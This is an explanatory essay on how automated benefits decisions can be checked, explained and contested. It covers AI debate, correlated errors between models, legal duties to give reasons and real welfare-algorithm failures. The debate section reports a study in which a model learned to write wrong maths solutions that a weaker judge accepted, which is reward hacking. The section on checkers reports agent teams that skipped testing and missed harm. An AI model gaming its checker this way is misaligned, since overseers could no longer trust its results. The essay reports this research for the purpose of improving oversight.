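Debate has been tested for longer, with more uneven results. In experiments up to 2024, it helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the judge see everything the debaters saw. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with a judge given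 the proposer's defence but no critic, using a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. For three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points, though in one of those pairs the gain was only 7 points when the instructions were simpler. For the other two pairs, the critic made no detectable difference.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an office could use old files to test whether both conditions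 hold before paying for a debate system.

Debate can also protect a checker during training, when any system that gains from the checker's approval may learn to mislead it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model earned rewards whenever a weaker judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems, and it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A model trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because it otherwise wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time.

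### Questions that the judge cannot look up

Comparing two earnings figures for March resembles these tasks. Deciding whether an illness is "serious" needs judgement, and the evidence on how well machines check such judgements is thinner and less encouraging.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on questions about little-known scientific and technical developments. The questions had right answers, but the judges lacked the expertise to know them. About half of the human participants started out with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Advice from a single AI system did not improve their accuracy.

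Language models acting as judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop too large to be due to chance. By contrast, the earlier study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges imitating the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after debates on disputed COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for the participants themselves. Results seem to depend heavily on the choice of model and how researchers set up its role, so an office could not use either study to predict how well its own checker would do.

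Grading work against written criteria comes closer to an official's judgement, because the only right answer is what human graders decided. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of AI judge, decision models and language models, on such tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision models' confident errors, even when given more effort and instructions meant to prevent them. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders. But if two different AI judges agree with each other more than with the people whose standard they are meant to apply, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

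### Errors that two models share

Mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong. A checker that misses 20% of these errors leaves 20. One that shares the first model's blind spots and misses 70% leaves 70. Suppose also that either checker wrongly objects to 30 of the 900 correct files:

| | Checker with different blind spots | Checker with shared blind spots |
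|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 30 |
| Errors left | 20 | 70 |
| False alarms | 30 | 30 |
| Files returned to officers | 110 | 60 |
| Checker's overall accuracy | 95% | 90% |

An accuracy of 90% is no better than a checker would get by approving every file. Busy officers might well prefer the worse checker, because it returns fewer files. The office needs to know how many of the first model's errors the checker catches, and neither accuracy nor the number of files returned measures this. To find out, the office needs past files on which it knows the first model was wrong.

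Adding checkers helps only if they fail on different files. A second checker that independently misses 20% would reduce the 20 remaining errors to 4. A copy of the checker with shared blind spots would leave most or all of the 70.

Researchers have found such correlations repeatedly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the fact that better models agree more often because they are right more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or a basic design.

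The newest measurements suggest that buying the checker from a different supplier only partly solves the problem of shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (November 2026), pairs drawn from 15 open models judged the same claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not remove the blind spot they shared. Reading the models' internal values did not solve the problem either, since errors in those readings were at least as correlated as errors in the answers. The paper notes that errors may correlate more when one model checks text that another has written, as it would in an office.

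Variety seems to help when models discuss a case. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges deliberate after a debate. Panels of seven different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels of three copies, the judges mostly conformed to the majority. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

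For a benefits office, a checker that works differently may be more useful than another language model. One example is a short program that compares the claimant's declared earnings with the employer's return. It can make mistakes, for instance if the two cover different numbers of weeks, but a caseworker's remark that the claimant was evasive won't affect its result.

### Checkers that do not look

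A checker may miss an error it could recognise because it never looks for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, one as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could do both on the patient records used, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

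With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. With the other four models, the gap ranged from about 1 to 36 points. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

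Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Each agent in a team tended to keep to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice the harm, and to try to fix it when they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, but for much less of the difference in the news task.

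Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

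The same thing could happen in the benefits office if one program checked the earnings figures, another the wording of the letter and a third the explanation of the score. Each could approve its part of the claimant's file while none checked whether the office should suspend her payment. This evidence suggests that making one of the three programs responsible for the whole file, with the power to send it back, would help more than adding a fourth reviewer.

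## Could a check between machines satisfy the law?

Suppose the benefits office had a checker that accepted every true explanation and rejected every false one. The office writes to the claimant that it has suspended her payment because her file scored 0.7 and an independent AI system has verified the explanation of the score. Everything in the letter is true, but it fails the duty to give reasons just as a bare score would.

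The office would have to put the explanation itself in the letter. The check would then give claimants assurance that the explanation matches what the model computed, which is hard for them to get today. The legal value of this assurance depends on what kind of explanation the checker tested and who ran the check.

### Reasons written by a language model

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical agency that scores written disability claims by their similarity to past successful ones. An applicant needs 100 points. The agency deducts 50 points if her medical record shows that she can walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker and can walk only 300 feet. That rule is easy to explain, but a learning program might find that the deduction should be 20 points in one group of cases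 and 30 in another, with further exceptions inside each group, until nobody can explain a claim's total. The agency could then ask a language model trained on past decisions to write an opinion supporting the result.

Pasquale and Malgieri think it should not. Language models fabricate facts and repeat biases. Drafting an opinion can also show a judge that their first view of the case was wrong, and a judge who leaves the drafting to a program loses that chance. They also argue that these models merely predict the next word and are "incapable of the reasoned application of law to facts". Even if developers fixed the fabrications and biases, the explanation would lack authenticity, because the model would have composed it to fit an outcome reached in some other way.

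Later results have undermined the claim about next-word prediction. It describes how a model produces text, which does not settle what the model can work out. By late 2026 language models had proved theorems that had been open for decades, in some cases with proofs that a computer checked line by line, so it is hard to maintain that they cannot apply an income limit to a set of facts. The claim is more plausible if limited to questions of judgement, such as whether a child's illness is "serious", because there is much less evidence that models answer these reliably.

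The argument about authenticity doesn't depend on the premise. A language model could be as skilled as the best benefits lawyer in the country and still have no information about why a separate scoring system returned 0.7. Greater skill would make the problem worse, because a very good lawyer can find a respectable ground for almost any outcome, and the claimant would be less likely to notice that the ground had played no part in the decision.

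A checker could help here, because it can rerun the scoring model and find out whether a stated reason made any difference. Suppose one of the model's inputs is the number of months in which the claimant's declared earnings differ from her employer's figures. The checker would need to ask two separate questions about each reason:

| Stated reason | Would the office still have flagged the file without it? | Does the law allow suspension on this ground? |
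|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the March earnings | no | yes |
| Mismatch in the March earnings | yes | yes |
| Four employers in a year | no | no |

A language model trained on past letters will tend to cite the mismatch whenever there is one, because sound letters cite it. In the second row, the file would have been over the threshold even without the mismatch, and the checker would show that the letter does not explain the flag. In the first row, Pasquale and Malgieri's objection is much weaker, because the flag did depend on the stated reason. It may also have depended on facts that the letter omits, such as the four employers, so the checker would have to look for those too.

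Even in the second row, an officer who has compared the figures herself can give the mismatch as her own reason. This fits Pasquale and Malgieri's view that a person with authority must apply the law to the facts. Their argument rules out using a language model to supply the reasons for the score, but it does not rule out using one to point an officer to evidence.

They themselves propose that automated scoring should be able to grant benefits but never refuse a claim that has crossed a low threshold of plausibility. They cite one year of US disability claims, in which the agency approved 36% of about 1.04 million applicants at first and 59% in the end, so more than 200,000 people waited for money they were due. Because of such delays, they would let the agency grant the strongest claims without individual written reasons, with regular audits and a general statement of how the system works.

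For the benefits office, the equivalent rule would let a low score close an inquiry but would not let a high score suspend a payment. Few claimants would want to contest a closed inquiry. However, if the model quickly approves the strongest claims, officers will know that it did not approve the claims that reach them, and they may read those claims with more suspicion.

### Explanations from the party under scrutiny

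Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, raise the more basic objection that the party under scrutiny usually writes the explanation. They distinguish disclosure, where outsiders get the documents, data or code and draw their own conclusions, from communication, where an organisation describes what it has kept hidden. Explanation tools are a form of communication. The supplier of a black-box model usually supplies the explanation too, and the paper cites research showing that suppliers can use this control to hide bias from outside auditors.

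They compare this to the European Central Bank, which came under pressure to be more open and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, while resisting giving access to the raw information. Their main example of the harm of opacity is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a learning algorithm used by the tax authorities disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. People who tried to challenge the system learned that officials could not see the algorithm's inputs, so a more fluent explanation from the same authority would hardly have helped them.

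Busuioc and colleagues wrote about a draft of the EU's AI Act that gave affected people no right to information about these systems. Article 86 of the final Act gives them a right to an explanation, but from the organisation that used the system, so the objection still applies.

A checker does not answer the objection if the supplier or the benefits office runs it. The office would choose the questions and decide which results to pass on, and it could replace a checker that objected too often. The claimant would then have two accounts from the same source. Other arrangements do better:

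| Who runs the checker | Who chooses the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | The supplier | It wants to sell the model |
| The benefits office | The office | It can drop a checker that objects too often |
| A regulator or ombudsman | An outside official | Few staff, and possibly a duty to keep results confidential |
| An expert appointed by a court | The court | Covers only the few cases that reach court |
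| The claimant's adviser | The claimant's side | Depends on access that the office controls |

In the last three rows, someone other than the party being explained decides what to ask, which answers most of the objection. Busuioc and colleagues would not be fully satisfied, because they also want authorities to disclose source code and design choices, and to use interpretable models where these perform as well. They would be right to object if the ombudsman's checker received only what the office chose to send, so an independent checker must be able to query the model the office is actually using.

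Outside scrutiny has already revealed problems that authorities missed. According to Busuioc and colleagues, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements. It had reported earlier that ministries knew little about the algorithms they outsourced, and that a responsible minister, when asked about quality, pointed to the supplier.

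Legal independence also does not guarantee technical independence. An ombudsman who used the same commercial language model as the office would miss the same errors. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) describe a related problem on social media, where platforms use the same data, algorithms and optimisation goals to target content at users and to remove illegal posts. Mistakes can also spread through feedback, because a system that has wrongly classified one post as infringing becomes more likely to remove similar posts. A checker trained on the benefits office's past suspensions would likewise learn the office's old mistakes as correct answers. Ombudsmen should therefore test the checker on files that their own staff have examined.

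### Algorithms that supervise algorithms

Several legal scholars have argued for supervision by machine, mostly with private companies in mind. The German administrative lawyer Mario Martini raised the idea in *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (Martini, 2017) and developed it in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (Martini, 2019), a report for Germany's federation of consumer organisations. The report describes "control algorithms" that search a system's decisions for anomalies, especially signs of discrimination, and work out which factors the system weights most heavily. They also test an explanation's faithfulness by checking whether the claimed link between facts and outcomes matches how the system actually decides.

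Martini considers control algorithms insufficient on their own, so he would also give regulators access to the source code, the learning mechanisms, the data and the results, along with a technical interface for testing the version in use at the time. People without such access can learn little about a system. The OpenSCHUFA campaign collected data from the public to investigate how the German credit agency SCHUFA calculates its scores, but the data were too few and too uniform to reveal much.

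Under his proposal, a consumer association that could show signs of unlawful practice would have the right to make the regulator run a test. He would not let associations use the interface themselves, because their tests might expose trade secrets or disrupt the system, and a single odd result might not reveal a real fault.

This seems right for a claim that the model disadvantages a whole group, because testing that claim requires many other people's files. It is less convincing when one claimant wants to know how her own file would have scored with her income corrected. A few dozen runs would put little strain on the system, and an authority that built its model with public money has a weak claim to trade secrecy. The office could also limit the number of runs, a precaution Martini himself mentions.

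Germany's Data Ethics Commission, of which Martini was a member, proposed stricter rules for systems with greater potential for harm. According to Linklaters' *How do you regulate an algorithm?*, supervisory institutions would keep systems with serious potential for harm under "always on" oversight. People could hardly provide that without software to do most of the monitoring.

Elkin-Koren (2020), in *Contesting algorithms*, proposes a different role for the second machine. An online platform's filter often serves a single goal, such as removing material that infringes copyright, and leaves out other values, such as fair use and free speech. The second machine would be a public AI system that represents those values and contests the filter's results.

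A benefits office could use a similar contesting system alongside a checker. The office's scoring model is one-sided because it looks for payments that may be wrong, and the checker would still pass any faithful explanation of it. The contesting system would search the file for reasons to keep paying, and might find the letter about the two bankrupt employers. This would help the officer even if nobody could explain the score.

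### Breath tests, doctors and auditors

A defender of machine checks could point out that officials often rely on results they cannot reproduce. Police officers use breath-alcohol meters they could not build, and benefits officers accept medical diagnoses they could not make. Route Fifty makes a similar comparison to financial auditors, whom investors trust without redoing the accounts, and argues for independent auditors of AI. On this view, an officer should be able to rely on a certified checker without understanding how it works.

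The comparison is fair for some checks. A laboratory can test a breath meter on gas with a known alcohol content, and rerunning the scoring model provides a similar reference for a checker. If the checker reports that the claimant's score falls from 0.7 to 0.31 when only her place of birth changes, a second program can establish whether the report is right. An official body could certify a checker for tests of that kind. But it has no reference sample for testing whether a checker correctly classifies an illness as "serious". Courts accept doctors' opinions on such matters partly because a doctor can explain a diagnosis, answer questions at a hearing and lose the right to practise.

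A breath reading also has a different legal role from a risk score. Where the law makes it an offence to drive above a certain alcohol level, the reading is direct evidence of the offence. A checker can show that the office computed a risk score of 0.7 correctly and explained it faithfully, but no benefits rule makes that score a ground for suspension.

People can also keep trusting a system when the evidence no longer supports that trust. Hundreds of people who ran local post offices were convicted in British courts for crimes such as theft and false accounting, largely because of shortfalls recorded by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. Horizon had serious faults, and many defendants never received the evidence about them. A claimant who faces a certified checker should therefore be able to see its record of errors as well as its certificate.

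### Who checks the checker?

If one AI system audits another, somebody also has to audit the system doing the audit. Route Fifty raises this problem and the possibility of a third level of AI to check the second. More levels would add little if they all tended to make the same mistakes. For some questions, though, the chain of checks can stop much earlier.

It can stop at a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose a checker has run 10,700 altered versions of the claimant's file and listed the scores. A court's expert doesn't have to trust the checker or repeat all its work. If the expert reruns 60 lines chosen at random, and at least 5% of the list is false, the chance of finding a false line is at least

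1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If a single line were false, the expert would have only about a 0.6% chance of picking it in this sample. But the claimant's lawyer can choose the lines on which the case depends and have them rerun. Neither method reveals tests that the checker should have run but didn't, so the lawyer also needs to be able to ask for new tests.

For other questions, the chain can stop at a program small enough for experts to examine in full, such as one that compares declared earnings with an employer's return.

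No rerun or short program can settle whether an illness is serious, so the chain of checks on that question has to end with a person. Courts also review one another's decisions, and that process ends at the highest court, whose judgments are final by law even though its judges can be wrong. A series of AI checks can likewise end with an official or a judge who has the authority to decide. That person has to be able to read the reasons, or the final decision will only repeat a machine's.

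### Challenge, review and responsibility

A machine check can give a claimant who wants to challenge a decision evidence that she could not produce herself. The scores of 0.7 and 0.31 would give her a strong case for reopening the file, and an independent checker could show that the office's explanation was false. But she also needs the office's reason in words she can understand, because she knows things that are not in the file. If the letter about the bankrupt employers had never reached the office, no checker could have found it. She would send it only if she knew that the number of employers counted against her.

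In court, a checker's report could serve as expert evidence. It could show whether place of birth affected the score, which an official's notes might never reveal. It could also help an English authority show that it had made proper inquiries about its model. Martini suggests a rule that would make such evidence easier to get. If a person presented signs of unlawful processing, the operator would have to prove from its logs that the system had complied with the law at the time, and would bear the risk if it could not. This would give offices a strong incentive to keep good records.

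The court would still have to judge the reasons themselves. A faithful explanation may reveal that the office relied on something unlawful, so passing the check cannot establish that the decision was lawful. In Canada, an authority must normally defend a decision on the reasons it gave, so a favourable report from the checker could not make up for inadequate reasons in the decision letter. Both sides would also need to be able to question the report. Otherwise the judge would be relying on a result that nobody in the courtroom could examine, like an officer relying on an unexplained score.

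Responsibility is the function a machine is least able to perform. ITPro's *Do we need an algorithm police?* quotes Felix Hufeld, then head of Germany's financial regulator, who rejected the idea that a board member could blame an algorithm for an error and held that ultimate responsibility must remain with management. A checker gives people one more thing to blame, since the officer can say that it approved the score, and the office can say that somebody certified the checker. Logs can help establish whether the mistake lay in the data, the model, the checker or the officer's reading of them, but somebody still has to answer for it.

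Martini would require operators of sensitive systems, at least above a certain size, to name a person who understands statistics, mathematics and computing. Like an actuary in an insurance company, this person would look for faults, report them internally and press for a remedy, and could be personally liable. In the benefits office, the named person could answer for how the model and the checker were chosen and tested. The officer would answer for suspending this claimant's payment, but it is fair to hold her responsible only if she was able to read the reason for the suspension and reject it.

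## What protects people when no adequate explanation exists?

Model complexity was at most part of the problem in two of the best-documented failures of automated benefits administration, and one of the two systems did not use machine learning.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It pays R370 (about $23) a month. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software then looked for the applicant's name in government databases, such as those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance, and checked with banks how much money had come into the applicant's account that month. If the deposits exceeded a limit, now R624, the application was rejected. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when stricter criteria took effect.

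A deposit is poor evidence of income. It could be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf, as Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out. In Twala (2025), the High Court in Pretoria held that "income" in the regulations means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and declared both the database check and the bank check unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly. The grant agency had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports, yet that check prevailed whenever the two disagreed. The court also struck down a rule that barred people from submitting evidence on appeal that the agency had not received with the application. It concluded that the government had persisted with the bank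 check to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). At the hearing, the campaigners who brought the case said that the databases had a wrongful exclusion rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals were rejected (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). No court has yet confirmed these figures.

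This was data matching with a fixed limit, so one sentence could have explained the decision completely: "R700 reached your account in May, and the limit is R624." The applicant would have recognised the R700 as a loan, but the appeal rules would not have let her prove it. A specific reason might have helped campaigners find the fault sooner, but it could not have corrected the definition of income or the old databases. An agency that wants fewer recipients also has little reason to act on what its explanations reveal.

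### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used machine learning to score childcare benefit applications by risk, and its officials could not see the inputs. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, one input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority had found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

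A better explanation could have helped here, because an official who read that foreign citizenship had raised a score might have objected years earlier. But a list of the model's inputs would have revealed the same thing without explaining individual scores.

Most of the financial ruin came from what the authority did after it became suspicious. It often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Manual investigations of childminding agencies, which used no score, also brought many families under suspicion. To protect families, the authority would have had to keep paying until it proved an error, and then reclaim only the amount it had overpaid.

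### An error somewhere near the file

Even when a model is at fault, an explanation of its output seldom proves that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König show why in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), using a decision tree trained on German borrowers' records. The tree refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 marks. A counterfactual explanation showed that it would have approved a loan of 1,382 marks. In LIME's explanation, too, asking for more money counted in the applicant's favour.

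That looks absurd. If such a small difference should not matter, the tree is wrong about one of the two applications. Either it should have granted the loan, or it should have refused the larger application as well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, when a counterfactual or an anchor conflicts with a correct intuition about how cases should be decided, the conflict shows only that the model decides some nearby case wrongly. A conflict with LIME shows even less. It means that an estimated probability is wrong somewhere nearby, which may not change any decision.

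The claimant whose file scored 0.7 would face the same difficulty. If she learned that the benefits office would not have flagged her had she had five employers instead of four, the office could reply that it should flag people with five employers too. This problem is separate from the uninformative explanations that Günther and colleagues studied, because even someone who knew exactly how the model treats every file would still have to show how it should have treated this one.

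### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore ask what evidence should persuade an authority by its own standards. Suppose the benefits office wants to flag a file when the true probability of an error, given the facts, is above 0.35. It does not know that probability, so it uses the model's estimate. It is not certain of the facts either, so it uses what it has recorded. The record has only 40 entries, so it leaves out most of the claimant's life. The decision can go wrong at each of these points, and each fault takes a different kind of evidence to detect.

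**Conflicting predictions.** A network's training starts from random values, and developers make other choices that could as easily have gone another way. The office could repeat the training 100 times with different choices and get 100 networks that are about equally accurate overall. Suppose that 55 of them flag the claimant's file and 45 do not. If flagging is correct, 45 networks are wrong about her, and if it is incorrect, 55 are. So the probability that this training procedure produces a network that is wrong about her file is

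P(wrong) ≥ min(share that flag, share that do not) = 45%

The bound applies before anyone knows which network the office ended up with, so she cannot conclude from it that her own flag has at least a 45% chance of being wrong. Once the office's network has flagged her, the flag is wrong only if the correct answer was not to flag, and a 55–45 split is little evidence either way. She can argue that the office decided by something close to a coin toss, and that it has no reason to prefer its own network to the 45 that would not have flagged her.

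That seems a good reason to refuse to suspend a payment on the score alone. Training 100 small networks takes little computing power, but the office would need to choose them at random so that it could not pick ones that agree. If all 100 flagged her, the bound would be zero and she would learn nothing from it, because networks trained on the same past files can share the same mistake.

**Wrong data.** Suppose the office recorded another person's earnings under the claimant's name, and the model returns 0.3 with the right figures. The office should then withdraw the flag. This conclusion depends on the model being otherwise correct, but the office can hardly dispute that while relying on the model. To find such errors, the claimant needs to see her 40 entries and have the office rerun the model on corrected ones.

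**Neglected facts.** The letter about the two bankrupt employers adds information that the model never considered, without contradicting the record. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence does not make decisions wrong more often on average, provided that the decision-maker makes the best possible use of it. An ideal decision-maker could always ignore the extra evidence. Real officers are less reliable and may be swayed by a well-written letter that proves nothing. The office also has no model that takes the letter into account, so the claimant has to persuade a person that it matters. South Africa's ban on new evidence in appeals ruled this out.

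Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU data protection law already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence. Their argument is good for data and new facts but more speculative for conflicting predictions, which the Court of Justice of the EU has not addressed.

### What counterfactuals can still do

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives counterfactuals a larger role, partly because it asks only for enough evidence to trigger a review.

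Discrimination is the clearest case. If the claimant's score falls from 0.7 to 0.31 when only her place of birth changes, the score's dependence on birthplace is itself the fault, because the office must not treat her differently for being born abroad. She does not need to know which score is more accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

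Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a job applicant who would have got an interview as a white man, but not if only her sex or only her ethnicity had been different. Somebody therefore has to test combinations of characteristics, and five forbidden characteristics give 31 combinations, counting each one alone.

Counterfactuals can also show a person which neglected fact to bring forward. In the paper's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so the link is reasonable in general. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Once he knows that his diet drove the prediction, he can explain why the pattern does not fit him. The same applies to the claimant and the letter about her employers.

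Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. A counterfactual will reveal a wrong entry if it happens to mention it, but nothing ensures that it will. Sending the claimant her record and asking her to check it is cheaper and covers every entry.

The paper proposes letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number is limited because outsiders could use many queries to reconstruct the model or infer private information. Case workers cost money, and people who learn how a model works may game it. The paper treats these drawbacks as acceptable and warns authorities against relying on counterfactuals alone as a cheap safeguard.

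### Rights to evidence

A reason is much easier to challenge when people can check it. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) discusses a customs order in Mumbai that cited two Supreme Court judgments. The company concerned could not find the judgments in any law report or database, and alleged that the commissioner had relied on AI. The Bombay High Court quashed the order in October 2026 with the consent of both sides, and made no finding on whether AI was used. If the order had been based on a risk score, the company could not have looked the score up anywhere.

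Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes to close that gap with a right to evidence. Someone told that her score was 0.73 would be able to submit altered inputs and see whether the result changed, before any lawsuit and without seeing the model's internals. To support the proposal, Stewart classified 168 legal disputes about algorithms by how much evidence the challengers had obtained:

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate among resolved cases |
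|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six failures with full access concerned online platforms. US law shields these platforms from liability for much of what users post, and evidence does not help a complaint that the law does not recognise.

The contrast between 9% and 97% greatly overstates what access would achieve. As Stewart acknowledges, the cases that reach court are not typical, and only 11 cases without access had ended. One person classified all the cases and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if they had only a general complaint. Stronger cases were therefore more likely to be classified as "partial", whatever documents the challengers had seen.

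The argument for the right holds regardless of these figures, because it is unfair to let people challenge a score and then deny them any means of testing it. Stewart notes that a challenge can also fail because there is no body to hear it, no standard for deciding it, or no correction when it succeeds. Giving South African applicants their bank data would have achieved little while the appeal body had to ignore what they said about it.

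### Records of decisions

For evidence to be available later, the benefits office would need to save the 40 entries as they stood on the day, the model version, the score, the rule it applied and what the officer checked before deciding. As a general standard for such records, Brandes proposes that a reader with only the record and the documents it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. The record must also be true, which in practice means that the deciding authority writes it when it issues the decision.

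Software can check only a small part of this. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. It caught every record with a required field missing and none of the other faults. For example, it accepted a record in which the rule, the limits and the route for a challenge were blank. If an officer writes "compared the March figures" without having done so, no check of the record alone will detect it.

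Record-keeping can also change behaviour for the worse. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who noticed a change thought it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing of entries or falsified them. An office can make this harder by having its software automatically log which documents an officer opened and when. The log would not prove that she read them carefully, but it would show if she had opened only one of two figures she claimed to have compared.

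### Using a model that people can follow

An office could avoid much of this trouble by not using a black box. In a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argued that a separate explanation of such a model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. When an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the user does not know whether her case is among the other 10%.

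Rudin also disputes that a simple model must be less accurate. When many different models fit the same records about equally well, as in the 100-network example, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. Her short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences is one of the interpretable models that matched COMPAS.

For the benefits office, such a model might look like this:

| Fact in the file | Points |
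|---|---|
| Declared earnings differ from the employer's return | 3 |
| Four or more employers in a year | 1 |
| Change of address in the past six months | 1 |

The office flags files with three points or more. A claimant with four employers and a new address has two points, so the office flags her file only if there is also a mismatch in her earnings. She can work out the effect of any correction herself, without asking permission to query anything. She can also object that the number of employers should not count, and the office can understand the objection.

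The evidence on tabular records mostly supports Rudin. Additive models sum a separate, readable contribution from each input. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Complex models may add especially little when predicting what happens in people's lives. In a 2020 study led by Matthew Salganik, 160 teams used thousands of variables to predict outcomes such as eviction for American families, and the best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

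The comparison between interpretable and black-box models could still change. Hollmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, beat the best earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. An office should therefore train both kinds of model on its own records and count how many more errors the black box finds for the same number of checks. If it finds ten more per thousand checks, it is hard to justify using scores that nobody can explain.

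A points table cannot process letters or images of faces. Simple models that count words are easy to follow but miss meaning, and models that work well on text and images are nearly always black boxes. An office can limit the role of these models. For example, a language model could find the sentence about the bankruptcies and fill in "employer closed: yes", an officer could confirm the entry against the letter, and the points table could then be used to calculate the score. Officers could check each entry this way, but nobody would notice a relevant sentence that the language model had skipped unless they read the file.

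A rule can also be unfair even if people can understand it. The South African bank check was simpler than any points table, but it treated loans as income.

### Testing before use

An explanation covers one file, so it cannot show how often a system is wrong or about whom. Only testing the system on many files can show this. A black box is as easy to test as a points table, because the tester compares outputs with the truth and does not need to know how the model produced them. Making the authority responsible for testing is also fairer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes that ordinary people cannot assess a model's reliability, and that developers and authorities should have to demonstrate it.

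Testing can catch problems that reading a model does not reveal. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It was an additive model with 15 inputs, so its developers could see how each one affected the score, but this did not reveal in advance the problems that testing found. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported in 2025 that an early version had wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers corrected for this. In a live trial in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it.

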